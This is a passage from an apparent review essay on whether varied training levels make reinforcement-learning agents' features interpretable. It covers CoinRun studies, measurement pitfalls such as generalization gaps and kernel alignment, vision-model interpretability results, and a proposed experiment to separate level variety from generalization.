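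Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent on only 10 CoinRun levels, for a million steps each. Grad-CAM maps of an agent that earned a bonus for curiosity came to highlight platform edges and collectible items, while a DQN's maps stayed diffuse. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the "only if" claim, even though 10 levels offer very little variety. A map can highlight a platform edge even if the network has no general feature for edges, since the agent may just recognize that edge on that level.

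Pandev also measured "attention diversity", which is how widely a map spreads over the screen, not how varied the training was. A separate image-compression network produced the study's clusters from the frames each agent had seen, rather than from the agents' hidden layers. Every agent trained on the same number of levels, so the study can't test the hypothesis. At most, it suggests that the training method also affects what the maps look like.

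*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) argues that generalization scores mean little unless random play is measured on the same unseen levels. In the Procgen version of CoinRun, random play scored about 3.3 out of 10 on unseen levels, completing about a third of them. The benchmark's official minimum is 5, the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen.

Hilton and colleagues used the original CoinRun, so these numbers don't carry over exactly, but they suggest that a 63% success rate may not be far above what an agent could achieve blindly. The agents trained on 100 to 1,000 levels may have learned little about recognizing objects on new levels, which would make their unreadable features less surprising.

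The gap between training and test scores can also mislead if it is used alone to predict interpretability, because weak and strong agents can both have small gaps. Keshari's CoinRun agents, trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps, scored 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on unseen ones. The gap was tiny because the agents performed poorly on both. Hilton and colleagues' agents, trained on 100,000 levels, also had a tiny gap, but they completed 99% of levels.

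Comparing hidden layers directly can also mislead. Centred kernel alignment, a common similarity measure, requires each pair of activations to come from the same input. Keshari used it to compare training frames with frames from unseen levels, and the similarity looked high. But comparing training frames with other training frames from the same points in the game gave the same value, so the measure reflected how far play had progressed, not whether the features were specific to the training levels.

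The largest relevant study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested nine image classifiers and collected more than 130,000 human responses. For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new images activated it more. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better on networks trained on 400 million images than on those trained on about a million, and no better on more accurate networks than on less accurate ones.

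This counts against the idea that more data always makes features more interpretable. It is weaker evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because a million photographs may already be varied enough, and the CoinRun ratings also stopped rising after 30,000 levels. In the thread *paper superposition memorization and double descent*, one of the toy study's authors remarks that classifiers of varied photographs are easier to interpret than classifiers of handwritten digits, perhaps because they overfit less. The difference in variety is much larger in that comparison, but photographs and digits also differ in many other ways.

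The vision results also depend on how researchers measure interpretability. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used computed scores and found large differences between networks. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower. Adding a penalty that encouraged sparse activations improved the scores, so variety isn't the only way to get more interpretable features.

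### The problem of visual variety

Hilton and colleagues added varied sprites and noise to the game, but the generated images were no clearer. On a simple reading of the hypothesis, the added variety should have made the visual features more interpretable and the images therefore clearer.

Hilton and colleagues suggest two changes to the hypothesis. First, a lack of variety in simple visual patterns may make features hard to interpret at every level of abstraction, perhaps because image generation has to work back through the earlier layers. Second, variety may matter only relative to what the task requires, since simple visual shortcuts still worked in the modified game.

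The second suggestion is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If more variety fails to help, one can always say that the task didn't require the agent to use it. To avoid this, researchers would have to show beforehand that the old shortcuts no longer work, for instance by showing that the original agent fails on the new sprites.

Unclear images also don't prove that the retrained agent's features are uninterpretable, since the original agent's coin feature was interpretable despite its unclear images. Labelling the retrained agent's features from real frames would have been a fairer test, but Hilton and colleagues don't report doing so.

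### An experiment that could decide

To separate the effect of variety from that of generalization, researchers could train agents on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 levels, with different amounts of regularization (measures that discourage overfitting) and about ten agents per setting. They could then compare agents that do equally well on unseen levels but trained on different numbers of levels. If these agents' features are equally interpretable, variety matters only because it helps agents generalize. If the agents trained on more levels still have more interpretable features, variety matters in its own right. A 300-level agent with clear object features would be strong evidence against the claim that interpretable features arise only if the training levels are varied enough.

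The test that Zimmermann and colleagues used with classifiers would work here, with patches of game frames in place of photographs, because its scores don't depend on whether a feature seems sensible. Raters would never see the value estimate, so its smoothness couldn't reveal how many levels the agent had trained on. The test should use both training levels and new ones, because a feature that detects one particular hill might be easy to predict on training levels but meaningless on new ones. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) describes an automatic score that agrees well with human results on classifiers. This score could make a large experiment practical, but someone would first have to check that it also works on game agents.

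Researchers should also delete features from the weights, as Hilton and colleagues did with buzzsaws, and check whether the labels predict how the agent then fails. Otherwise, they could find features that are easy to name but have little effect on play.

Part of this needs no new training, because Hilton and colleagues have published the weights of their agents for every number of training levels. Anyone could score the features again with proper blinding, which would show whether the original trend was real. Separating the effect of level variety from that of generalization would still require training new agents.
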